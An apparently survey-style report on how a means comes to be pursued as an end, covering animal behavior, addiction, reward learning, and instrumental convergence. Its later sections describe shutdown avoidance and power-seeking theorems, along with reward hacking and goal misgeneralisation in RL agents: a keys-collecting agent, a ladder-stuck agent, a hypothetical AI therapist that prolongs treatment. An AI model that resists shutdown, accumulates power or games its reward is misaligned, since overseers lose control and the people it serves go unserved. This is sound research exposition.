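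Their other animals make this explanation convincing. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after weeks or months they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. One pig became so slow that it didn't earn enough food in a day, and eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet. Some chickens that had to knock plastic capsules off a slide instead dragged them into the cage and hammered them on the floor. If these animals had simply come to value the objects, it would be odd for each species to handle them the way it handles food. Making the animals hungrier also strengthened the effect, whereas a pig that was planning how to get food would have delivered the coins faster when it was hungrier.

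Reinforcement may still have been part of the cause. Enquist and colleagues simulated the raccoon by combining a learned value for the coin with an inborn bias towards holding on to it. In their model, the probability of an action depends on its learned value $v$ and on a number $\beta$ that sets how strongly that value affects choice:

$$\Pr(B)=\frac{e^{\beta_B v_B}}{\sum_{B'}e^{\beta_{B'} v_{B'}}}$$

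In the simulation, $\beta$ is 3 for keeping the coin and 1 for everything else. Suppose the only options are depositing the coin, with a value of 2, and keeping it, with a value of 0. The simulated raccoon then keeps the coin 12% of the time. Once the coin's learned value raises the value of keeping it to 1, the raccoon keeps it 73% of the time, even though it still values depositing the coin twice as much. This explains why the trouble appeared only after training had begun to work.

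*The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* (2023) offers a simpler account, in which the presence of food triggers food-related activity without any need for reinforcement. The raccoon's behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish the two accounts, because the coin both predicted food and was handled near it.

### "Wanting" without "liking"

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued in 1993 that addiction can separate wanting a reward from enjoying it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence gathered since. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean incentive salience, the pull that the brain's dopamine system gives to rewards and to the cues that predict them. This pull can draw attention and set off pursuit without conscious desire. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward.

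Some of their evidence comes from rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. The rats would not eat or drink on their own, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they still licked their lips with the usual signs of pleasure. Other experiments produced strong attraction without pleasure. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, which engages the dopamine system, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it mild electric shocks. These rats touched the rod repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to get back to it, though the shocks remained unpleasant. However, the researchers produced this attraction by stimulating the brain directly, which is very different from ordinary reinforcement.

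In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless, but still pressed the cocaine button more often. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Robinson and Berridge trace such changes to sensitisation, in which repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to drugs and their cues. This change can last for years after the person stops using the drug.

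Incentive salience also attaches to objects that merely signal a reward. In the standard experiment, a metal lever appears for a few seconds before food drops into a dish, and the rat gets the food without having to do anything. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the dish and wait, while others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and sniff or bite it. Both groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food. According to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022), the lever draws sign-trackers' attention, they will work to get it, and it makes them seek the reward more eagerly.

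The attraction can make an animal miss the reward. According to *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (2012), Hearst and Jenkins put pigeons in a long box with a light at one end and a food tray at the other. The light came on before the food, and the pigeons walked over to peck the light, even when the food was available so briefly that they missed it. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) found that rats' goal-tracking decreased when the reward lost its value, while their sign-tracking was resistant to the change. None of the rats was a pure sign-tracker, which suggests that both tendencies can exist in one rat and respond differently to devaluation.

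A cached value could explain some of this. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, report evidence that sign-trackers rely more on model-free learning, and goal-trackers on model-based learning. They also cite modelling work suggesting that sign-trackers update a cue's value more slowly. A rat that updates slowly would keep visiting the lever for a while after the food lost its appeal, just as the ape's tool kept its value after the food became worthless.

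Two findings are harder to explain this way. First, the learned value in the ape example changes only through experience, but Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which a rise in dopamine immediately made rats strongly attracted to a cue they had learned to avoid, before they had any chance to relearn its value. Second, Robinson and Berridge report that rats show stronger sign-tracking towards a lever that is followed by food half the time than towards one that is followed by food every time. Under the update rule, rats should prefer the reliable lever, because if the food is worth 10, that lever has a value of 10 and the uncertain one has an average value of 5.

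Researchers still disagree about what dopamine contributes. Many think it signals prediction error, the difference inside the brackets of the update rule. During training, the dopamine response moves from the food to the lever in sign-trackers, as that theory predicts, but not in goal-trackers, even though they also learn that the lever predicts food. Heck and colleagues conclude that dopamine makes the cue attractive and doesn't just record what the cue predicts. They also discuss theories in which prediction errors help make the cue attractive.

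Incentive salience therefore adds a motive whose strength can change with the state of the brain. It also weakens the case for linking craving to habit. Robinson and Berridge object to calling every behaviour that survives devaluation a habit, because intense "wanting" can also sustain it. They point out that someone with an addiction may have to solve new problems every day to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a purchase.

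### Surplus keys

In an early artificial case, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play a game in randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. Touching a key adds it to the agent's inventory, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent received reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

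In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it had no use for half of them. Sometimes it left chests shut and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues say the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

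The training mazes explain why such a policy could develop. Keys were scarcer than chests, and each key could open another chest. An agent that went after every key would score well, and it would come across keys more often than it received reward, so they were easier to learn about. It also had little reason to hurry. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a chest opened fifty steps late still kept about 95% of its value. The agent received no reward for collecting keys, so this case differs from one where the designer rewards the wrong thing.

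*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game and defines the two possible goals more exactly. Under the true goal, keys have only instrumental value. Under an alternative goal, the agent gets credit for keys as well as chests. In most mazes with three keys and ten chests, both goals lead to similar behaviour, because a key collector will eventually open chests too. In mazes with ten keys and three chests, the behaviour usually differs, because collecting every key means long detours. If the alternative goal gave one point for each key and each chest, the seven surplus keys would add seven points under it but be useless under the true goal. A designer who saw only mazes with three keys and ten chests would have little chance of noticing which goal the agent had learned.

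Even the long detours don't prove that the agent wanted keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and that they only needed to show that one plausible wrong objective did. They also say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The agent had also never trained on mazes with surplus keys. If it had learned during training that a key was worth one chest, that estimate was correct there, and it never had a chance to learn that an eleventh key is worth nothing when there are only ten chests.

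There may be no single answer to what such an agent values. Its network has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues compared them in another game, where the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of a level because the coin had always been there in training. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. They did not report the same comparison for keys, so their results don't show how much value the critic assigned to a surplus key.

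### Which grade of attraction each case reaches

The weakest grade of attraction is a stored value that experience would correct. It is enough to explain the cases of the ape's tool, Wolfe's poker chips and Skinner's rat, because in each the means still led to food or had only just stopped doing so. Cronin's pigeons also fit here, although they would have needed a better memory or clearer signals rather than more experience of the same lights.

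The raccoon fits none of the grades well. If it rubbed the coin because it had stored the wrong value for it, practice should have corrected the error, but the rubbing got worse. The coin also kept leading to food, so the case can't show that a drive outlived its original use. Since the rubbing came from the way raccoons handle food, it is poor evidence that reinforcement can turn a means into an end.

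Sign-tracking comes closer to the second grade, in which an agent treats something as an end. Sign-trackers will work for the lever itself, and how strongly it attracts them does not depend only on how much food it predicts. But the lever is a signal rather than a means, because the food arrives whatever the rat does. The experiments show that a predictor of reward can become attractive, and applying this to tools or money requires a further inference.

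Addiction most resembles the strongest grade, Allport's drive that outlasts its original purpose, because sensitised "wanting" can last for years without the drug and without much expectation of pleasure. But people don't usually start taking a drug as a means to something else and then come to want it for itself. The drug also changes the dopamine system directly, which a coin or a battery pack cannot do. Robinson and Berridge now think that some vulnerable people develop a similar sensitisation through gambling, without a drug. That would make the mechanism more relevant to money, though money still serves its original purpose for a gambler because it can buy things.

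The keys-and-chests agent could belong to either of the first two grades, or it may have followed a routine with no goal at all, and its path through the maze would look the same in all three cases.

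## What goes wrong when a reward function counts a means as an end?

Langosco and colleagues never rewarded their maze agent for collecting keys, but it sought keys anyway. Designers can cause similar behaviour more directly by rewarding the means itself, as the warehouse designer did by adding a point for every battery pack.

Marklund and colleagues built a small mathematical example in which bonuses for useful steps do serious harm, even though they might seem likely to lead an agent along the path a person would take. With the numbers used below, crediting the means with 1% of the final reward is enough to make the agent behave as badly as possible.

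### Conflating reward with value

Marklund and colleagues use two quantities for each state in their example. The true reward $r(s)$ is what people want from that state for its own sake. The value $V_*(s)$ is what an agent following the best policy can expect from that state onwards. Because the agent never stops, its total reward could grow without limit. They therefore judge a policy by its average reward per step, and measure value by how far future rewards exceed or fall short of the best policy's average.

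The designer gives the agent a proxy reward $\hat r(s)$, which may differ from the true one. The proxy conflates reward with value if

$$c\,\hat r(s)+k=(1-\beta)\,r(s)+\beta\,V_*(s)$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. Rescaling the proxy or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best, so only $\beta$, the degree of conflation, matters. At $\beta=1$, the proxy rewards the agent for a state's value and ignores its true reward.

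The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. At each step there, it can try to reach the means, which has a reward of −1, and it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the means, it can stay or go on to the end, which has a large reward $M$. After the end, it always returns to the common state.

If $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. Suppose the proxy gives 5 points for the means and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the means, where its true reward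 is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, as long as $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. By their formulas, when $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ passes about 2%. Giving the means 5 points corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 6%, which is above that threshold. When $\epsilon$ is small and $M$ is large, the threshold is roughly $\epsilon+1/M$, so it falls as the end becomes rarer and more valuable.

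They identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation. First, the agent can seldom revisit high-reward states. If $\epsilon$ were 0.5, the full cycle would take only four steps and earn about 26 points per step by the proxy, so the agent would not stay at the means for 5 points. Second, the agent can often revisit some state that has high value but a true reward well below average. If the agent had to leave the means after one step, it could collect the 5 points only once per cycle, and the error would do no harm.

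The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments that meet both conditions, but they leave a general proof to future work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Planning for something craved

Like the robot that plots a route past the most packs, the agent that stays at the means may plan very well. It can know that the end is one step away and how long the whole cycle takes, and still correctly choose to stay, because staying earns 5 points per step and completing the cycle averages 1.03. It would stay even if the designer removed the 100 points at the end, whereas an agent that pursued the means only to reach the end would stop pursuing it. The theorem is about policies that maximise the proxy,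 but a network trained with that proxy might not learn such a policy.

Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to an AI system that avoids being shut down. If people want the system to shut down, and its reward function gives it credit for steps towards doing so, the system could earn more reward by staying on and taking such steps forever. Its craving for the rewarded steps creates a forecasted need to stay on, because it must be running to take them. The researchers describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but that doesn't quite fit their own account, in which the rewarded steps are the end and self-preservation is a means.

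### How people's choices can teach the wrong reward

Reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often have a program learn one from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the program looks for a reward function that would explain many such choices. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. The probability of choosing clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is then

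$$P(h \text{ over } h')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t)-\sum_{t} r(s'_t)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in totals into a probability between 0 and 1.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people also think about what will happen after a clip ends. Someone comparing clips of chess games may often prefer the one in which the opponent loses a queen, even though they care only about winning. In the paper's model, people add the value of the clip's last state to the rewards earned before it.

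If people do choose this way, the usual method learns value in place of reward. Suppose two clips start in the same state and each show one step. The starting state contributes equally to both, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states the agent reaches. Since the method assumes that people judge by reward alone, it treats this difference in value as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is the maximum degree of conflation.

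In the three-state example, with the common state set at 0, the method would learn a reward of about 97 for the means and 99 for the end. The means scores almost as high because the end is only one step away. Under this learned reward, staying at the means earns 97 points per step, while completing the cycle earns less than 2. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the agent would get stuck whenever $M$ is above about 1.01, which covers almost every case in which reaching the end is worthwhile. With longer clips, the method would learn a mixture of reward and value instead.

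The proof assumes that people know the true values and that their choices follow the formula exactly. Real choices are messier, so experiments are needed to measure how much value ends up in the learned reward.

### Stuck on a ladder

Marklund and colleagues' main example from a more complex environment is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using rewards learned from comparisons between clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung, where the learned reward was high, and stayed there.

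Marklund and colleagues note that completing the level ends the game, so the agent cannot repeat its success, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. The game therefore has the same structure as their example, and the agent behaves as they would predict.

It is less certain that human anticipation caused the high reward on the ladder. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced human judgements with a program that selected the clip with the better game score, so the labels did not reflect any anticipation of what would happen next. The agent on the ladder seems to have learned from a reward model taken from a successful run. Training with human labels failed on this game, so that model's labels probably came from the program too. Some versions of the training also automatically ranked clips of an expert player above clips of the agent. This could have taught the model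 to reward whatever the expert did on the way to the key, including climbing the ladder.

The experiments with human labels are better evidence that people reward means. Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators still preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This feedback created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Human labels gave clearly worse results than the program's labels in three games, including Montezuma's Revenge. They gave better results in one, Beamrider, probably because the annotators' preferences happened to guide the agent well.

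Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the learned reward only when they froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it. When annotators kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down the unwanted behaviour as soon as it became common. Such exploitation may therefore not last if someone is watching and can recognise it.

Marklund and colleagues accept that developers would correct an obvious failure, but they worry that the agent would then find another means that earns reward. They imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive compulsive disorder by having patients resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, the therapist could keep setting one-minute exercises forever, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop. This failure would be harder to notice than an agent standing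 on a ladder, because each session would look like ordinary treatment.

### Riding in circles

Rewards written by hand can cause the same problem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their description, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of every circle led towards the goal, so the agent could earn the same reward again on each lap. The circles are around the start in the original description, although Marklund and colleagues say that the agent circled the goal.

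OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* (2016) describes similar behavior in an agent playing a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish laps quickly, but the game rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent kept circling to hit the same targets and never completed a lap. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this, which fits what Ibarz and colleagues later found.

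### Paying for progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how designers can give such bonuses without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that says how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

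where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains points by moving to a more promising state and loses them by moving back.

Klassen illustrates this with a simplified version of the bicycle task, in which the agent loses 1 point for every move and $\gamma$ is 1. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, the agent gains 2 − 1 = 1 point by moving forward and then back, and it can repeat this forever. With potentials that rise by 3 at each stage, the agent also loses 3 points when it moves back, so it loses 2 points over the two moves, as it would with no bonus.

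For the warehouse robot, the potential could be the number of spare battery packs it is holding. With $\gamma$ at 1, taking a pack from the shelf earns 1 point and putting it back loses 1, so doing both earns nothing overall. The designer's original bonus gave 1 point for every pickup and deducted nothing for returns, so the robot could earn unlimited points by repeatedly picking up and returning the same pack.

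A robot that hoards packs and never puts them back also gains nothing. In a task that ends, the potential must be zero once the task is over, so a robot holding sixty packs at the end of the shift loses the sixty points it gained by collecting them. In a task that never ends, discounting has the same effect. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, taking a pack adds 0.9 points, and each later step with the pack subtracts 0.1. The discounted sum of those later deductions is exactly 0.9.

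This works for any bounded potential because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. When the agent goes on for ever and $\gamma$ is below 1, everything cancels except the first term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total bonus depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't make one policy better than another. The robot still has good reason to gather five packs before a ten-hour shift, because they help it move crates. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of change is safe in every environment. Without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't rule out that any other bonus will make a worse policy look best.

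The guarantee covers which policy is best but does not cover how quickly an agent will find it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit to learning depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the rewards already in the environment. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

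Information is another means that designers reward. To encourage exploration, they may give an agent a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it sees next, but the agent can then get stuck watching a "noisy TV" that changes channels at random. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the potential method to such bonuses by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced so far. One such potential is the number of different places the agent has visited, which never falls and stops rising once the agent has been everywhere. Lidayan and colleagues proved that if a potential is bounded and never decreases, a bonus based on it cannot make an agent settle on a policy that scores well with the bonus but badly on the real task. They also tested a bonus of this kind in Mountain Car, a standard learning problem, where it improved exploration without distorting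 the goal.

### Rewards learned as advantages

Ng and colleagues recommended using the value function as a potential, so a reward can safely include the value of a state as long as the agent is rewarded for changes in that value. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that some learned rewards may come close to this by accident.

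Knox and colleagues think that people judge a clip by how good the agent's decisions were. The advantage of an action measures how much worse it is than the best action available, so the best action scores 0 and worse actions score below 0. If people choose between clips in this way, the usual method learns an approximation of the advantage and treats it as a reward. They proved that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because it amounts to adding the bonus from Ng and colleagues with the value function as the potential.

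In the three-state example, the average score per step depends heavily on which quantity the method learns. The table gives the scores for $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$.

| What the agent does | True reward | Proxy with 5 for the means | Value used as reward | Advantage used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the cycle | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 5 | 97.06 | −1.97 |
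| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |

Each score in the last column is 0.97 below the true one, so the policies stay in the right order. People's choices could therefore lead to the best policy or the worst one, depending on whether they judge an agent's decisions or the position it has reached.

In practice, a program learns the advantage only approximately, and the errors can lead an agent to go round in circles. This is partly because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine how high the scores should be overall, since adding the same amount to every step leaves the difference between the clips' totals unchanged. If the scores are too high, a loop that returns the agent to its starting point may have a positive total. An agent that maximises the learned reward will then repeat the loop and never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent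 will try to finish, even in tasks where it would do better to carry on.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using simulated choices. They compared an agent that treated the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest advantage at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could tell which would do better from whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive total and whether the agent ought to finish the task. Adding clips that continued after the end of the task, with no further reward, brought the scores closer to the right level but did not fully solve the problem.

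Another weakness of advantages is that they depend on what people believe about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot in a grid with treasure to its right. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it goes left. A program that interprets this choice as reflecting an advantage, and correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

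They propose learning two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for value. The person's mistaken belief then shows up as a high value for the left edge, while the reward function still rewards reaching the treasure. They prove that this recovers the person's goals if a reward function can express those goals and if the person prefers whichever clip they imagine leading to the better future. In simulations, the method worked even when the simulated people had false beliefs. But Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult. In the three-state example, a reward function with just over 2% of value left in it would still keep the agent at the means.

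## Why would a planner want resources it does not value?

Past reinforcement or a faulty reward function can attract an agent to a resource, but a planner can want one without either. If it calculates that its goal will require a resource, it can want that resource even if it has never had it and would get no reward for having it.

As an illustration, suppose that a program has to buy computing in advance for a job. The job will need between 1 and 10 units, and every number is equally likely. Each unit costs 1. Each unit that turns out to be missing costs 4, because the program then has to find it in a hurry. If $N$ is the number of units the job needs, buying a $k$-th unit is worthwhile when

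$$4\,\Pr(N\ge k)>1$$

The job will certainly use the first unit, so buying it saves 4 for a price of 1. The job will use an eighth unit only if it needs 8, 9 or 10, which has a probability of 0.3, so buying the eighth saves 1.2 on average, still more than its price. The ninth would save only 0.8 on average, so the planner buys 8 units.

The planner buys eight units, well above the average need of 5.5, and in seven cases out of ten it will have some left over. These leftovers come from precaution, like the translator's savings after a good year. If the planner learns that the job will need between 1 and 5 units, it buys 4, and if someone cancels the job, it buys none. Its demand depends on the forecast and stays limited even when it has plenty of money left.

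### What removes the limit

The planner's demand for computing is limited because its job is finite. An open-ended goal can remove that limit. Suppose the planner's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and each unit of computing produces digits it values at 2. At a price of 1, every unit is worth buying, so the planner stops only when its money or the supply runs out. But if digits get harder to calculate, so that the $k$-th unit adds a value of only $20/k$, the planner stops at about 20 units, even though it would still value more digits.

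A long horizon also raises demand. If computing units last for several jobs, a tenth unit saves 0.4 on each job, so it is worth buying once the planner expects three jobs. The planner has no use for an eleventh unit, however many jobs it expects, unless resources can produce more resources. If it can rent out spare units for 0.05 per job, each one pays for itself after 20 jobs, and a planner that expects more than 20 should buy as many as it can rent out.

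When a planner has rivals, the amount of a resource it needs depends on how much they have. Suppose two programs compete for a job worth 20, and the one with more computing power wins it. If both have 8 units, either can take the lead by buying one more, but the other can then overtake it by buying two, so no fixed amount guarantees a win. Each program also has a reason to buy units just to keep them from the other.

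Deep uncertainty can have a similar effect when the penalty for running short is large. Suppose the penalty for each missing unit is 1,000 instead of 4. A planner that knows the job can't need more than 10 units buys 10. If it instead thinks the chance of needing at least $k$ units is $1/k$, it buys about 1,000. Satisficing, which means aiming only for a good enough result, may not restore the limit if the planner can never be sure it has achieved one.

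### From one job to almost any goal

The planner's reasons for buying computing depended little on the job. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro generalized this kind of observation in *The Basic AI Drives*. According to the philosopher Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*, Omohundro thought that an intelligent agent would probably want to survive, preserve its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if nobody knew what it ultimately wanted.

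The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012, which he called instrumental convergence. He combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together, the two claims suggest that people might predict some of what a very intelligent agent will do without predicting its goal. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alexander Turner, who later worked on the mathematics, gives the examples of an agent that wants paperclips, one that wants blue pixels in a webcam image, and one that wants people to look happy. All three could use more computing power, though none of them values it as an end.

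Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) rests the convergence argument on the usefulness of power. Some critics object that people seek power because evolution gave them an appetite for it, which machines will not share, but Carlsmith replies that the argument never relied on such an appetite. In this report's terms, the critics are denying a learned or inherited craving, while the argument is about a forecasted need. Carlsmith takes more seriously the objection that it may not be hard to train systems not to seek power if people actively try, which evolution did not do.

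Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt to prove a version of the argument in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes their model in detail. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to get the highest total score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so raises its score elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. For example, if the region's condition can affect the agent's score by at most 5 points and the resources would earn 8 elsewhere, the agent takes them.

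Thorstad finds these results unsurprising. He cares little about coffee beans, for example, but still grinds them every morning. He also points out that the model takes as given the weight an agent places on each region. If designers give a high weight to the region where people live, the same mathematics implies that the agent will send resources there. The model describes how a planner with fixed priorities would treat resources, but it can't establish that the planner's priorities will be bad.

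### Counting the goals that favour more options

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built resources into their model. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues began instead with the options available to an agent.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door lets it choose among three others. The agent cares only about where it ends up. It values the four outcomes at 10, 6, 3 and 0, but an observer doesn't know which outcome has which value. There are 24 ways to assign the values. In 6 of them the left-hand outcome is worth 10, so the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right. If all four outcomes are equally likely to be best, the agent prefers the right door three times in four. The same is true for any four values with a single highest one.

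Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They consider every version of a reward function that can be made by swapping its rewards between states, and prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Shutdown usually leads to one state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leaves many others within reach, so most versions favour staying on.

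They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

$R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most discounted reward an agent with that function can expect from state $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change its current state's reward. The fraction in front depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and keeps the result from growing without limit. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the state behind the left door, where the agent can only stay, has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can pick any of three final outcomes has a power of 3/4.

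On this definition, whether something is a resource depends on the surroundings. Turner's example is money, which gives people on Earth a lot of control over their future but would do little for someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

An agent that would benefit from having options may still have no reason to pursue them. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can eat candy now or wait, and waiting lets it choose between chocolate and a hug. If the agent cares a lot about the future, waiting is best for two-thirds of goals. If it cares only about the next step, waiting and eating candy are equally likely to be best, because it ignores what waiting would make possible.

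Keeping more options open can also mean taking a longer route to the goal. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner corrected his earlier interpretation of the results with the example of someone choosing between college and trade school. College leads to two careers and trade school to a third, but a trade-school graduate can still go to college afterwards. Starting at trade school therefore gives the student more power, because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two students in three should go straight to college, since trade school would only delay them.

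The theory also does not predict endless accumulation. Turner notes that consumers gain money to spend it, and that agents usually give up their power at some point to get what they want. An agent that craved the resource itself would not have this reason to give it up.

The theorems also rest on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in and follows the best possible policy for its reward function. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping rewards can turn a preference for the smaller set into a preference for the larger. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents accumulate resources at the expense of others.

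### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely follow the best possible policy, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Suppose that for every setting that sends the agent through the left door, three rearranged versions of that setting send it through the right, and no two left-door settings share any of these three. Then at least three times as many settings lead right as left.

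Turner and Tadepalli take their examples from Pac-Man, where the player can either run into a ghost or escape it and reach a cherry or an apple. One procedure has no goal, only a setting from 1 to 6 in whole numbers, and Pac-Man runs into the ghost only if the setting is 1. Another picks an outcome at random. Both are retargetable, but a procedure that always runs into the ghost isn't. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, because much of a method's usefulness comes from being able to direct it to many tasks.

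At the two doors, the random procedure would end up on the right three times in four, as often as a planner with an unknown goal, even though it makes no forecasts and has no desires. An agent can therefore show the tendency in these theorems without forecasting a need. Even the optimal policies in the earlier theorem could be tables of cached values learned through long experience.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine how training affects the argument. They define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal that fits the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove under some simplifying assumptions that it will probably avoid shutdown. Goals that fit the same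 training rewards can still lead to different behaviour in a new situation. For example, opening chests and collecting keys led to much the same behaviour until the mazes had surplus keys.

### Does the count describe real goals?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the counting method. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the doors example, suppose nine harmless variants replace the left-hand outcome, and the agent can choose between them. There are then 12 outcomes, and the right door is best only three times in 12.

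Thorstad sees two ways for defenders to respond. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see the variants as nearly the same and value them about equally. He sympathises with the second response, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including in the original shutdown example.

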